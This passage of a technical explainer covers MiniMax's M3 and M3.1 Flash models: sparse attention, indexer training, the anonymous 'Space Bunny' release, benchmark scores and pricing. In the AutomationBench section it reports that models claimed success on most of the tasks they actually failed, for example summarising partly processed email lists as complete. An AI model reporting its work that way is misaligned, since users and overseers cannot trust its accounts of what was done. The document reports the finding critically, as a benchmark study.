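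| Context (tokens) | Full attention (MB) | MSA: index keys (MB) | MSA: keys and values (MB) | MSA as share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 102 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 128 | 2.1 | 12.7% |

As the context grows, an MSA layer reads a fixed amount of keys and values, but the amount of index keys it reads grows in proportion to the context. At 1 million tokens, index keys make up over 98% of what the layer reads. Each index key is one eighth the size of the keys and values it stands for, so MSA always reads at least one eighth as much as full attention.

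The saving for the whole of M3 is somewhat smaller because its first three layers use full attention. Those three layers read 3.1 gigabytes per token and the 57 sparse layers read 7.4, for a total of 10.5 gigabytes, compared with 61.4 if all 60 layers used full attention. On a chip that fetches 8 terabytes per second, this reduces the time spent reading the cache from 7.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per token. The three full-attention layers account for 29% of the data still read, and the later M3.1 Flash uses sparse attention in those layers too.

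MSA doesn't save memory. The server still stores the full cache, plus about 7 gigabytes of index keys at 1 million tokens.

### Prefill and the order of reading

In prefill the limit is usually arithmetic. Lai and colleagues estimate the number of operations needed to process a text of *N* tokens in one layer as

$$F_{\text{full}} = 2 H_q d N^2, \qquad F_{\text{MSA}} = H_{kv} d N^2 + 4 H_q d N \cdot 2048$$

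where *H*<sub>q</sub> is the 64 query heads and *H*<sub>kv</sub> the 4 groups. The first part of the MSA formula is the indexer, and the second is attention over the selected tokens. For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, MSA needs 28.4 times fewer operations than full attention. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the length, as in full attention. It is cheaper because it has 4 heads instead of 64 and doesn't have to average any values. At this length, it already accounts for 89% of MSA's remaining operations, and the saving can never exceed a factor of 32.

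The order of the work had to change for the reduction in operations to save time. If the chip processed one query at a time and loaded the 16 blocks each query needs, it would fetch the same data repeatedly, because neighbouring queries often need the same blocks. In a prompt of 1 million tokens, it would load each block an average of 2,048 times per group.

MiniMax reversed the loop, a method it calls "KV outer gather Q". The chip takes one block of keys and values, gathers all the queries that selected it, and processes them together. By the paper's estimate, this raises the number of operations per byte fetched from about 16 to about 85. Nearly every query selects the first block of a text, so the software divides that block's queries among many processors.

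In the new order, the chip computes each query's result in up to 16 pieces, one per block, and combines them afterwards. For each piece, it stores the weighted average of the values and the sum of the exponentials used as weights. If one block gives an average of 2 with a sum of 9, and another gives an average of 12 with a sum of 1, the combined result is (9 × 2 + 1 × 12) / 10 = 3, exactly what ordinary attention over both blocks would give.

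Choosing the blocks also takes time, so the indexer skips the exponentials in the usual attention formula, which don't change which scores are highest. MiniMax's routine for finding the top 16 blocks ran 5.1 times as fast as the standard PyTorch one at 128,000 tokens. The company also says its attention code is more than four times as fast as two open-source programs for sparse attention.

On NVIDIA H800 chips at 1 million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured prefill as 14.2 times faster than with full attention and decode as 7.6 times faster. The prefill speedup is half the theoretical 28.4 because the formula leaves out the time spent selecting blocks and gathering queries. The decode speedup is close to the 7.9 that the byte counts above imply.

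### How MiniMax trained the indexer

A language model is normally trained by measuring how a small change in each parameter would affect its predictions. This doesn't work for the indexer, because a small change in a score usually leaves the same 16 blocks selected, so the predictions don't change.

MiniMax therefore gave the indexer a separate goal, which is to predict where the main attention will look. Training turns the indexer's scores into weights that add up to 1, and compares them with the average weights of the 16 query heads in the group. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

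$$D = \sum_{j} P_j \log \frac{P_j}{P_j^{\text{idx}}}$$

Here *P* is the main attention's average weight for token *j* and *P*<sup>idx</sup> is the indexer's. If the main attention gives three tokens 70%, 20% and 10% and the indexer gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the penalty is 0.18. The penalty is zero when the two sets of weights match.

In early trials this penalty also affected the rest of the model. The model could reduce the penalty by simplifying its attention until the indexer could predict it, and its scores on short texts gradually fell. With a stronger penalty, training sometimes broke down within a few hundred steps. MiniMax solved both problems by letting the penalty change only the indexer's parameters.

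At the start of training, the indexer's choices are almost random and the model's attention patterns change quickly. MiniMax therefore trains with full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the indexer learns from it, then switches to sparse attention. After the switch, the penalty covers only tokens in the selected blocks, so it doesn't account for relevant blocks that the indexer overlooks.

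### Experiments against full attention

Lai and colleagues tested MSA on a model with 109 billion parameters, of which 6 billion were active. They trained one version with full attention and one with MSA throughout, except during the warm-up. For a third version, they converted a full-attention model to MSA after 2.6 trillion tokens. Each version was trained on 3 trillion tokens in total.

| Test | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
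|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens (retrieval) | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens (retrieval) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 75.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
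| VideoMME (video) | 41.1 | 45.5 | 39.7 |

The version trained with MSA from the start matched or beat full attention on most tests. The converted version did worse on most of the tests in the table, but across all 34 tests in the paper it was about level with full attention, scoring higher on 16 and lower on 15. Some of these differences are probably chance, since each version was trained only once. For example, it is hard to see why reading fewer tokens would improve the understanding of web pages by 13 points. Still, the results make it unlikely that MSA causes a large general drop in performance.

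The longest quality tests used 128,000 tokens and covered only the converted model, after another 140 billion tokens of training on long texts. It averaged 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks. It scored higher at finding several marked facts (98.9 against 96.6), but lower at ranking and using retrieved documents (32.5 against 34.6) and at finding the most common words in a text (45.0 against 46.4).

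These tests leave much of Sun's earlier concern unresolved. MiniMax's earlier hybrid had also done well on the usual tests, and its weakness had appeared only at larger scale. M3 is four times the size of the test model and accepts eight times as much text as the longest test. The paper compares how well the three models predict the text of agent tasks, and finds them almost identical, but it doesn't have them carry out the tasks. Lai and colleagues list closing a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

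The paper gives good evidence that choosing blocks by content is better than choosing them by position. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave a second model the same token budget but had it always read the first block and the most recent text. Throughout training, it predicted the text of agent tasks worse than the model with MSA.

### MiniMax's comparison with M2

MiniMax says that at 1 million tokens, M3 needs one-twentieth of M2's compute per token, processes the prompt more than 9 times as fast and generates output more than 15 times as fast. M2 accepted only about 200,000 tokens, so no customer could have run it at that length. The launch post doesn't specify the hardware or the number of simultaneous users.

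The decode figure probably describes a single attention layer. M2 has twice as many key-value heads as M3, so if its heads are the same size, each of its layers would read 2,048 megabytes at 1 million tokens. That is 15.7 times the 130 megabytes an MSA layer reads, close to the 15.6 in Miao's diagram. Over all layers, the ratio falls to about 12 because three of M3's layers use ordinary attention. Including the weights lowers it further, because M3 has to read more than twice as many active parameters as M2. A user would notice a large speedup at this length, but probably less than 15 times.

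### Other sparse methods and what blocks can miss

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, selects individual tokens instead of blocks. *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on speeding it up, gives its score for an earlier token *s* as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Several small indexer heads each compare a query with the token's key, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The weights *w*, which depend on the current token, determine how much each head counts. All of DSA's query heads then read the same selected tokens, whereas MSA selects tokens separately for each of its four groups. DSA can pick out scattered tokens more precisely, but MSA reads memory in long continuous stretches, which is faster on most chips.

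MoBA, a method from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, selects blocks as MSA does, but uses much larger ones and scores each block by the average of its keys. In the four-token example above, it would choose the block of 2s and miss the 6. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, measured how much averaging can reduce accuracy. They asked two MoBA models to find a single fact in a long text. The models succeeded 94% and 86% of the time with full attention, but 21% and 15% of the time with MoBA's selection.

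All three methods must first select what to read, and that step is not itself sparse. *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that scoring and selecting tokens took 53% of the time to process a 1-million-token prompt on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 58% on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. Newer designs try to reduce this work. GLM-5.3 reuses one layer's selection in several others, and, according to *DoSA* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and LongCat-2.0 combine such reuse with an index in several levels. In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) arrange the index as a tree, so the model can reject a large part of the text after a single comparison. They calculate that this would become faster than MSA at around 500,000 tokens, but they modelled MSA's speed rather than measuring it.

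Selecting whole blocks also limits how many separate places the model can read. Suppose a programmer asks for every call to a function, and the 40 calls are in 40 different blocks. One MSA group in one layer can read at most 15 of those blocks besides the current one, so other groups and layers have to find the remaining calls. Most of the 2,048 tokens the group reads will be irrelevant code around the calls. A method that selects single tokens could reach all 40 calls within the same 2,048-token limit.

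Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off at the Chinese company Xiaomi in *HySparse2*. They trained two versions of a model with 80 billion parameters. Both versions selected 1,024 tokens, but one selected them in blocks of 64 and the other selected them individually. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the version that selected individual tokens scored 56.1 against 49.6 on a retrieval test, and 21.1 against 12.9 on a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation. It also scored 34.9 against 29.4 on following links through a graph. An earlier version of Xiaomi's design had used blocks because general tests showed no substantial disadvantage, and the weakness became clear only in long agent tasks.

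The result may not carry over fully to MSA, which reads twice as many tokens and has a trained indexer in each sparse layer. In MiniMax's own test, block size had little effect. With the total number of tokens held constant, increasing the block size from 32 to 128 raised the RULER score at 8,000 tokens from 72.5 to 73.8 and lowered it at 32,000 from 66.1 to 64.6. But both lengths are short for M3, and the small loss was at the longer one.

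Taking the highest score in each block ignores how many of the block's tokens are relevant. A block of 128 tokens that each score 3 would receive far more attention in total than a block with a single 4 and 127 zeros, yet MSA ranks the second block higher. This could hurt tasks that depend on many weak clues, such as counting common words, where the converted model lost 1.4 points.

Averages can also hide failures. Zhang and Chen traced most of one model's retrieval losses to three key-value heads. Giving those heads full attention raised the model's score from 54% to 97.5% at 64,000 tokens. They didn't test MSA, which uses the highest score and so avoids the averaging that caused the problem there. But each MSA index query serves 16 query heads and learns from their average. If one head gives 80% of its attention to a token that the other 15 ignore, the average is only 5%, so the indexer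 gets little training signal to rank that token highly. Lai and colleagues report that the indexer finds most of the important blocks on average, but it could still regularly fail for a few heads.

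## The launch of 19 October 2026 and the scores MiniMax reported

An early version of M3.1 Flash went online in September under the name Space Bunny. Developers used it for almost four weeks without knowing for certain whose model it was. When MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October 2026, it confirmed that the model was its own and published scores on a largely new set of benchmarks.

### Space Bunny

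Space Bunny appeared on 23 September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and on OpenCode, a coding agent that works with various models. Both offered it for free without naming its developer. In *Space Bunny*, a post on a hosting company's blog, Blanco (2026) lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum answer length of 524,288 tokens. The model accepted text, images and video, as M3 does.

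Testers traced Space Bunny to MiniMax through its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies build their own tokenizers, so one may split "recalibration" into two tokens and another into three. Services usually report how many tokens a prompt used, so a tester can send the same text to an anonymous model and a known one and compare the counts. Dozens of matches on unusual strings are unlikely to be chance. Blanco describes two studies that used this method to compare Space Bunny with MiniMax's M3 and M2.5. One found matches in all 50 cases and the other in all 24.

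The matches pointed to MiniMax's family of models but not to a particular one, because a company often uses the same tokenizer for several models. Blanco considered the other evidence weaker, including the long context, which M2.5 didn't have, and press reports of leaked test files with "M3.1" in their names. Blanco gave no weight to Space Bunny's answers when users asked who had made it. On 27 September MiniMax announced a preview of M3.1 Flash but didn't confirm any connection to Space Bunny.

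The model was popular from the start. OpenCode processed 6.8 trillion tokens with it on 24 September, more than with any other model that day, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026). Many users shared websites they had made from rough drawings. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 tried this for *AI圈杀出新顶流，神秘太空兔能用涂鸦做网站* (2026). It sketched a record shop's page, using a circle for a record and wavy lines for text, and had a working website in under five minutes.

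On the afternoon of 19 October, MiniMax posted a video of a carrot-shaped rocket taking off. *MiniMax认领Space Bunny，M3.1 Flash即将正式发布* (陈, 2026) reported the video as the company's claim to the Space Bunny model. In its launch post later that day, MiniMax wrote that Space Bunny had been an early version of M3.1 Flash and had processed more than 200 trillion tokens.

That averages about 7.7 trillion tokens a day over 26 days. The number of separate jobs was far smaller than the total suggests, because agents resend their history with every call. The 40-call bug fix described earlier uses 1.96 million input tokens, so 200 trillion tokens would be enough for about 100 million such jobs. The model was also free. At the launch prices, the same volume of input would have cost users between $3 million and $30 million, depending on how much came from the cache. Many developers therefore found the model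 good enough to use for free, but the total doesn't show how many would have paid for it.

### The scores at a glance

MiniMax published its results as a table and several charts, but its launch post discusses only M3.1 Flash's scores. Most of the rivals' scores below come from 爱范儿's *全网霸屏的神秘太空兔揭晓，来自MiniMax新模型* (2026), the fullest written account of the table. The AutomationBench scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from a French report, *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax*.

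OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3. The suffix "1017" marks the version of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October, two days before MiniMax's launch.

| Test | Work tested | Tasks | M3.1 Flash | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | Office workflows across web applications | 600 | 62.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 60.5; Claude Opus 5 50.3; GPT-5.6 Sol 45.8 |
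| BankerToolBench | Junior investment bankers' work | 100 | 76.2 | Claude Opus 5 76.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software development | – | 73.7 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 77.0; Claude Opus 5 74.0; GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 108 | 61.7 | Kimi K3 58.3; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 54.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in real software | 152 | 29.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 about 38; GPT-5.6 Sol about 30.6 |
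| CyberGym | Reproducing security flaws | 1,507 | 82.2 | GLM-5.3 84.5; GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6; Kimi K3 80.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | Agent tasks with 256,000 tokens of material | – | 60.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol 60.0; MiniMax M3 49.3 |

M3's 49.3 on LOCA-Bench is the score MiniMax published with that model in June.

### AutomationBench, with a sample task

M3.1 Flash's best result against its rivals was on AutomationBench. The test comes from Zapier, whose software links other companies' web applications so that, for example, a new order in an online shop can automatically create an invoice. The test uses simulated versions of 47 applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026). Its tasks are split equally among sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources.

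The agent receives one instruction and then works alone for at most 50 steps. Nobody tells it which applications hold the information it needs. One tool searches the applications' technical documentation by keyword and returns the five best matches, and another sends a request to an application.

In one of the published examples, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap at 2 p.m. on 20 February 2026. The agent has to find out from a policy in a spreadsheet which of them takes priority, add a "rescheduled" label to the title of the other, and post a summary with both ID numbers in a Slack channel. If the Zoom meeting has the lower priority, the work breaks down into about seven steps:

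1. List the Zoom meetings and find the one at 2 p.m.
2. Find out which calendars exist.
3. List the calendar events on 20 February.
4. Check the inbox for emails that override the policy.
5. Read the priority policy in the spreadsheet.
6. Change the title of the Zoom meeting.
7. Post the summary in Slack.

The fourth step is easy to miss because the instruction doesn't mention email. Zapier deliberately made the tasks harder with details like this, irrelevant records, similar names and strict business rules.

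A program then checks the final state of the applications, regardless of how the agent got there, and gives no partial credit. An agent that retitled the right meeting but left the calendar event's ID out of the Slack message would score zero. The program also checks for unwanted actions, so an agent can't succeed by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right person.

M3.1 Flash's 62.2% corresponds to 373 of the 600 tasks completed and DeepSeek's 60.5% to 363, a lead of 10 tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 302 and GPT-5.6 Sol 275.

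All-or-nothing scoring turns small differences in reliability into larger differences in score. As a simplified example, suppose every task has seven steps like the one above, each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the steps are independent. The probability of completing the task is then

$$P = p^7$$

A score of 62.2% would require *p* to be 93.4%, compared with 93.1% for DeepSeek's score and 90.6% for Opus 5's 50.3%. On this assumption, a 12-point lead over Opus 5 comes from getting fewer than 3 more steps right in every 100.

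Ten tasks is also a small enough lead to be chance. If a model completes a share *P* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

The standard error of M3.1 Flash's score is the square root of 0.622 × 0.378 / 600, or about 2 points. A different set of 600 similar tasks could easily have put DeepSeek first, but the leads over Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much too large to be reversed this way. Repeating a test on the same tasks changes the result less, typically by up to 1 point according to Shepard and Salimans. MiniMax's table gives M3.1 Flash 62.2% and its chart gives 62.8%, a difference of about that size.

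The scores are much higher than those in Zapier's original paper, where the best models in April were Claude Opus 4.7 with 9.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6%. Some of the difference is progress, but the sets of tasks probably also differ. Zapier takes its leaderboard scores from a private set of more than 600 tasks, which it used further techniques to make difficult. MiniMax's 600 tasks match the public set, which *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for business automation, also uses for version 1.0.6. The scoring has also changed, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026) notes that version 1.0.6 removes credit that a model could earn without doing anything.

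Public tasks can also end up in training data, or a developer can train a model on close imitations of them. *AssetForge* compares its training data with all 600 public tasks and finds no overlap. MiniMax doesn't mention a similar check in its launch post, but says that M3.1 Flash ranks among the top models on AutomationBench-AA, a separate version that Artificial Analysis runs.

With a score of 62.2%, the model still fails 227 of the 600 tasks, and a user may not notice. When Shepard and Salimans examined failures in April, they found that Opus 4.7 had reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91% and GPT-5.4 on 84%. In a typical mistake, a model processed only some of the items in a list, such as 12 emails, and then wrote a summary as if it had processed them all. Models with similar scores can also have different abilities. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost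 the same total, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed.

### Banking

Handshake AI's BankerToolBench has 100 tasks like those that senior investment bankers give to junior ones. Lau, Dücker and colleagues created the tasks with 502 current and former investment bankers (*BankerToolBench*, 2026). The bankers needed 5 hours per task on average, and up to 21 hours for the longest.

One type of task is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The agent has to collect the company's financial results, project them forward, decide how much debt and equity the buyer would use, and calculate the buyer's return under different assumptions. It must then deliver a spreadsheet with working formulas, and in some cases slides or a memo that agree with it. The agent can use stock market data and company filings, but only those available on the date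 when the task is set.

Bankers wrote a marking scheme for each task, usually with more than 100 criteria. Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). Another AI agent opens the finished files and marks them, so the grading is less certain than in AutomationBench, where a program checks for exact values.

A score of 76.2 doesn't mean that a bank could use 76% of the work. Suppose a marking scheme has 10 critical criteria, 30 major, 30 minor and 40 that are nice to have, with weights that add up to 380. If the score is the weighted share of criteria passed, an agent that failed only four critical criteria would score 89%, even though those errors could make a financial model useless. In April, the best model, GPT-5.4, passed slightly more than half of the criteria, and the bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client.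 M3.1 Flash and Opus 5 have clearly moved beyond that level, but the score alone doesn't show how many of their files a banker would accept.

### Software development

MiniMax describes DeepSWE as a test of complex software tasks in which a model has to understand existing code, add features, fix faults and check its own work by running tests. This is broader than SWE-bench, where the model only has to repair a reported bug. For example, a DeepSWE-style task might be to add a new export format to an accounting program without breaking the old ones.

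M3.1 Flash scored 73.7%, between GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0% and Opus 5 at 74.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 scored higher than all three, at 77.0%. Riley quotes the same figure from DeepSeek's announcement, so MiniMax may have copied the score instead of running the model itself. If so, the two companies may have used different agent software, which would make the 3.3-point gap harder to interpret.

智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026) mentions a second coding test, which it calls SWE Refore Bench and describes as a test of code repair. M3.1 Flash scored only 23.0 on it, but that was more than twice DeepSeek's score. Which of the two models ranks higher on coding therefore depends on the test.

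### Computer use and professional work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through the screen, as a person would. The original OSWorld of 2024 had 369 mostly short tasks. The new version has 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that most tasks involve at least two applications or services that depend on each other's information. A task might require the agent to read figures on a website, enter them in a spreadsheet and use the result in an email.

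M3.1 Flash's score of 61.7 can't be compared with M3's 70.1 on OSWorld-Verified, because that version of the older test has shorter tasks, which leave less room for error. An agent with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but 8% of 250-step tasks.

MiniMax says M3.1 Flash ranks first among Chinese models on OSWorld 2.0. It leads Kimi K3 by 3.4 points, or fewer than four of the 108 tasks. By the formula above, the standard error is up to 4.7 points, so the ranking isn't secure. The score falls between 61.1% (66 tasks) and 62.0% (67 tasks), so it can't be a simple count of completed tasks from one full run. MiniMax must have counted partial successes, averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

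Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of jobs. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. Its developers created the tasks with over 250 experts and chose fields in which the work isn't physical. Agents use real programs on Windows and Linux, through both the screen and typed commands, to produce files. Graders compare those files with reference solutions that the agents can't see.

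Tasks can earn partial credit between 0 and 1, but only a score of 1 counts as a full pass (*AgentTime*, 2026). MiniMax reports that M3.1 Flash passed 29.6% of the 152 tasks, or 45. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 30.6%, one or two tasks more, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 38%, roughly 13 more. With 152 tasks, the standard error for M3.1 Flash is 3.7 points, so it was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Opus 5.5 was probably better. MiniMax based its main argument in this test on price, since M3.1 Flash was the cheapest model on its chart.

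Passing 30% of such tasks is still a strong result for a low-priced model. In the benchmark's original paper from June, common combinations of models and agent software fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average. But MiniMax's 152 tasks probably span several levels of difficulty, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress since June.

### Security

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym to test whether agents can reproduce real software vulnerabilities. It has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, according to 凤凰网's *不到72小时，DeepSeek和MiniMax双双交卷，Flash集体挑战旗舰* (2026). To reproduce a vulnerability, an agent must find an input that triggers it. For example, if an image viewer doesn't check the width given in a file, the agent might write a file with a false width that makes the program read past the end of its memory.

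M3.1 Flash's 82.2% on CyberGym corresponds to about 1,239 vulnerabilities. CyberGym has many more tasks than the other tests, so its standard error is only about 1 point. But the differences between M3.1 Flash and its rivals are also small. It scored 2.3 points below GLM-5.3, 1.4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2 points above Kimi K3.

Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one, because the agent knows there is something to find. MiniMax also had its own security experts test the model on code review, patching, attacks on test systems and malware analysis. The company reported that the model did well but published no scores for these tests.

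### Effort levels and test settings

M3.1 Flash always reasons before it answers. Users can choose among five effort levels, from Low to Max, which influence how much it reasons. M3 let users turn reasoning off, which NVIDIA recommended for work where speed mattered.

The difference matters most for simple requests. A program that sorts incoming emails into three folders needs only a word of output per email, but M3.1 Flash will write some reasoning first even at Low. MiniMax reports a median output speed of over 170 tokens per second. At 170, 500 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by about 3 seconds, and 5,000 tokens delay it by about 29. Hiding the reasoning doesn't shorten the delay, because the model still has to generate it. Blanco also points out that OpenRouter ran Space Bunny at Max unless the user chose otherwise, so some early impressions of the model's quality and speed were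 probably based on its highest setting.

MiniMax's charts show how much the effort level affects the scores.

| Test | Low | High | xHigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 52.8 | – | – | 62.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | 68.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

On AutomationBench, M3.1 Flash scored 10 points higher at Max than at Low, completing 60 more tasks. Even at Low, it beat the score MiniMax reported for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, moving from High to xHigh added 4.0 points, while moving from xHigh to Max added only 1.6. M3.1 Flash was almost level with Opus 5 at Max but 5.9 points behind at High. The scores in MiniMax's main table are therefore close to the best the model can do, and developers who choose a lower level to save time or money can expect lower scores.

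The launch post doesn't specify the agent software, the number of runs or the effort levels of the rival models. These choices can change scores by as much as the differences in the table, as M2.1's results with different agent programs showed. For Agents' Last Exam, 爱范儿 reports that MiniMax used the best-performing software and settings for each model. This is a reasonable way to compare the models' best results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

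### Which rivals and tests MiniMax chose

The reported scores suggest that M3.1 Flash matched expensive models of the previous generation on several tests. MiniMax made a broader claim, that the model had reached the level of leading models. Most of the comparisons in the coverage are with models that already had successors. The press accounts of MiniMax's table give scores for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as 爱范儿 mentions in *和 Opus 5.5 同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1 让 Flash 开始超纲了* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 models were also available, and users had compared Space Bunny with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before the launch. Opus 5.5 appears only for Agents' Last Exam, where it was about 8 points ahead of M3.1 Flash.

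A comparison with Opus 5.5 that 爱范儿 published on 2 October was more favourable. The site tested the M3.1 Flash preview with prompts that other people had used to make videos and animations with Opus 5.5. The reviewer preferred M3.1 Flash's version of a 15-second design portfolio because its colours and sections fitted together better. This reflects one reviewer's taste in a few examples, so it can't establish a general ranking.

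DeepSeek was a more direct competitor, since its V4.1 Flash had a similar price. 爱范儿 and 智东西 together give scores or a ranking for both companies' models on five tests. M3.1 Flash was ahead on AutomationBench, OSWorld 2.0, SWE Refore Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions on which it scored 43.4 without tools. DeepSeek was ahead on DeepSWE. But M3.1 Flash's lead on AutomationBench was within the margin of error, and 智东西 describes its lead on Humanity's Last Exam as slight. DeepSeek's OSWorld 2.0 score may be from its September version, because 爱范儿 gives the model's name there without the "1017" suffix. Both sites selected results from a longer table, so a count of wins would depend on which tests they chose.

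The choice of tests also makes it difficult to measure progress since M3. At M3's launch in June, MiniMax reported results for SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, BrowseComp, MCP Atlas and OSWorld-Verified. None of these tests appears in the text of the new launch post or in the detailed Chinese accounts of the table. There were good reasons to stop using some older tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, where M3 scored almost the same as M2.5. But M3 scored only 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, which left plenty of room for improvement.

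The exception is LOCA-Bench, where M3.1 Flash scored 60.3 with 256,000 tokens of material, 11 points more than M3. If MiniMax tested both models in the same way, this is substantial evidence of improvement on the long agent tasks it designed them for. Both models use sparse attention, and MiniMax says it made M3.1 Flash's sparser to increase its speed. The higher score suggests that any resulting loss was smaller than the gains from other changes, at least at a quarter of the full context length.

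## What the model costs to use

M3.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.015 per million cached input tokens, regardless of prompt length. In mainland China, the rates are 1, 4 and 0.1 yuan. The rates hadn't changed by November, when the software company Puter checked MiniMax's price page while preparing *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026).

The table compares these rates with those for M3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the closest rival in price, as of late October 2026. Prices are per million tokens, in the order input, output and cached input.

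| Model and tariff | Dollars | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 0.15 / 0.60 / 0.015 | 1 / 4 / 0.1 |
| M3, prompts up to 512,000 tokens | 0.30 / 1.20 / 0.06 | 2.1 / 8.4 / 0.42 |
| M3, longer prompts | 0.60 / 2.40 / 0.12 | 4.2 / 16.8 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 / 0.60 / 0.003 | 1 / 4 / 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.30 / 1.20 / 0.006 | 2 / 8 / 0.04 |

The three models differ most in their discounts for cached input, which costs a fifth of the normal input rate on M3, a tenth on M3.1 Flash and a fiftieth on DeepSeek.

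### What M3 cost by October

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June at a list price of $0.60 for input and $2.40 for output, with 50% off for the first week, according to *MiniMax launches M3* (van Weelie, 2026). On 12 June, Tencent Cloud, which also hosts M3, announced that it would halve its own prices for the model from 15 June (东方财富网, *腾讯云：下调MiniMax-M3、Hy-MT2-Pro模型价格*, 2026). MiniMax's price page, *Pay as You Go*, later showed the list prices crossed out and labelled the reduction "Permanent 50% off".

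M3's half-price discount was still in force in October. *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Caixin the day after M3.1 Flash's launch, gives yuan rates for M3 that match the discounted dollar rates. Customers who switched from M3 to M3.1 Flash therefore paid half as much for input and output and a quarter as much for cached input. Comparing M3.1 Flash with M3's original list price, which is four times as high, exaggerates the cut because MiniMax had stopped charging that price before October.

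The price drop is larger for long prompts, because M3's rates double when a prompt exceeds 512,000 tokens. With nothing cached, a 500,000-token prompt costs 15 cents on M3. A 600,000-token prompt costs 36 cents on M3 and 9 cents on M3.1 Flash. If an agent's history grows past the limit, M3's price per token doubles from that call on.

M3 users can also pay 1.5 times the standard rates for priority, which gives them faster and more reliable responses. MiniMax lists no such option for M3.1 Flash.

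On launch day, MiniMax closed M2.5 and M2.7 to new customers and scheduled their shutdown for 18 November. Puter reports that MiniMax now sends subscribers' requests for those models to M3.1 Flash.

### One agentic task and the claim of 70% lower cost

If token counts are in millions and prices are per million tokens, the cost of a task is

$$\text{cost} = N\,p_{\text{input}} + C\,p_{\text{cached}} + W\,p_{\text{output}}$$

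where *N* is the new input, *C* the cached input and *W* the tokens the model writes, including its reasoning.

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls averaging 100,000 input tokens each, for a total of 2 million, and 90% of that input comes from the cache. The agent also writes 50,000 tokens in total. On M3.1 Flash, the 200,000 new input tokens cost 3 cents, the 1.8 million cached tokens cost 2.7 cents and the output costs 3 cents, for a total of 8.7 cents. Without caching, the same task would cost 33 cents.

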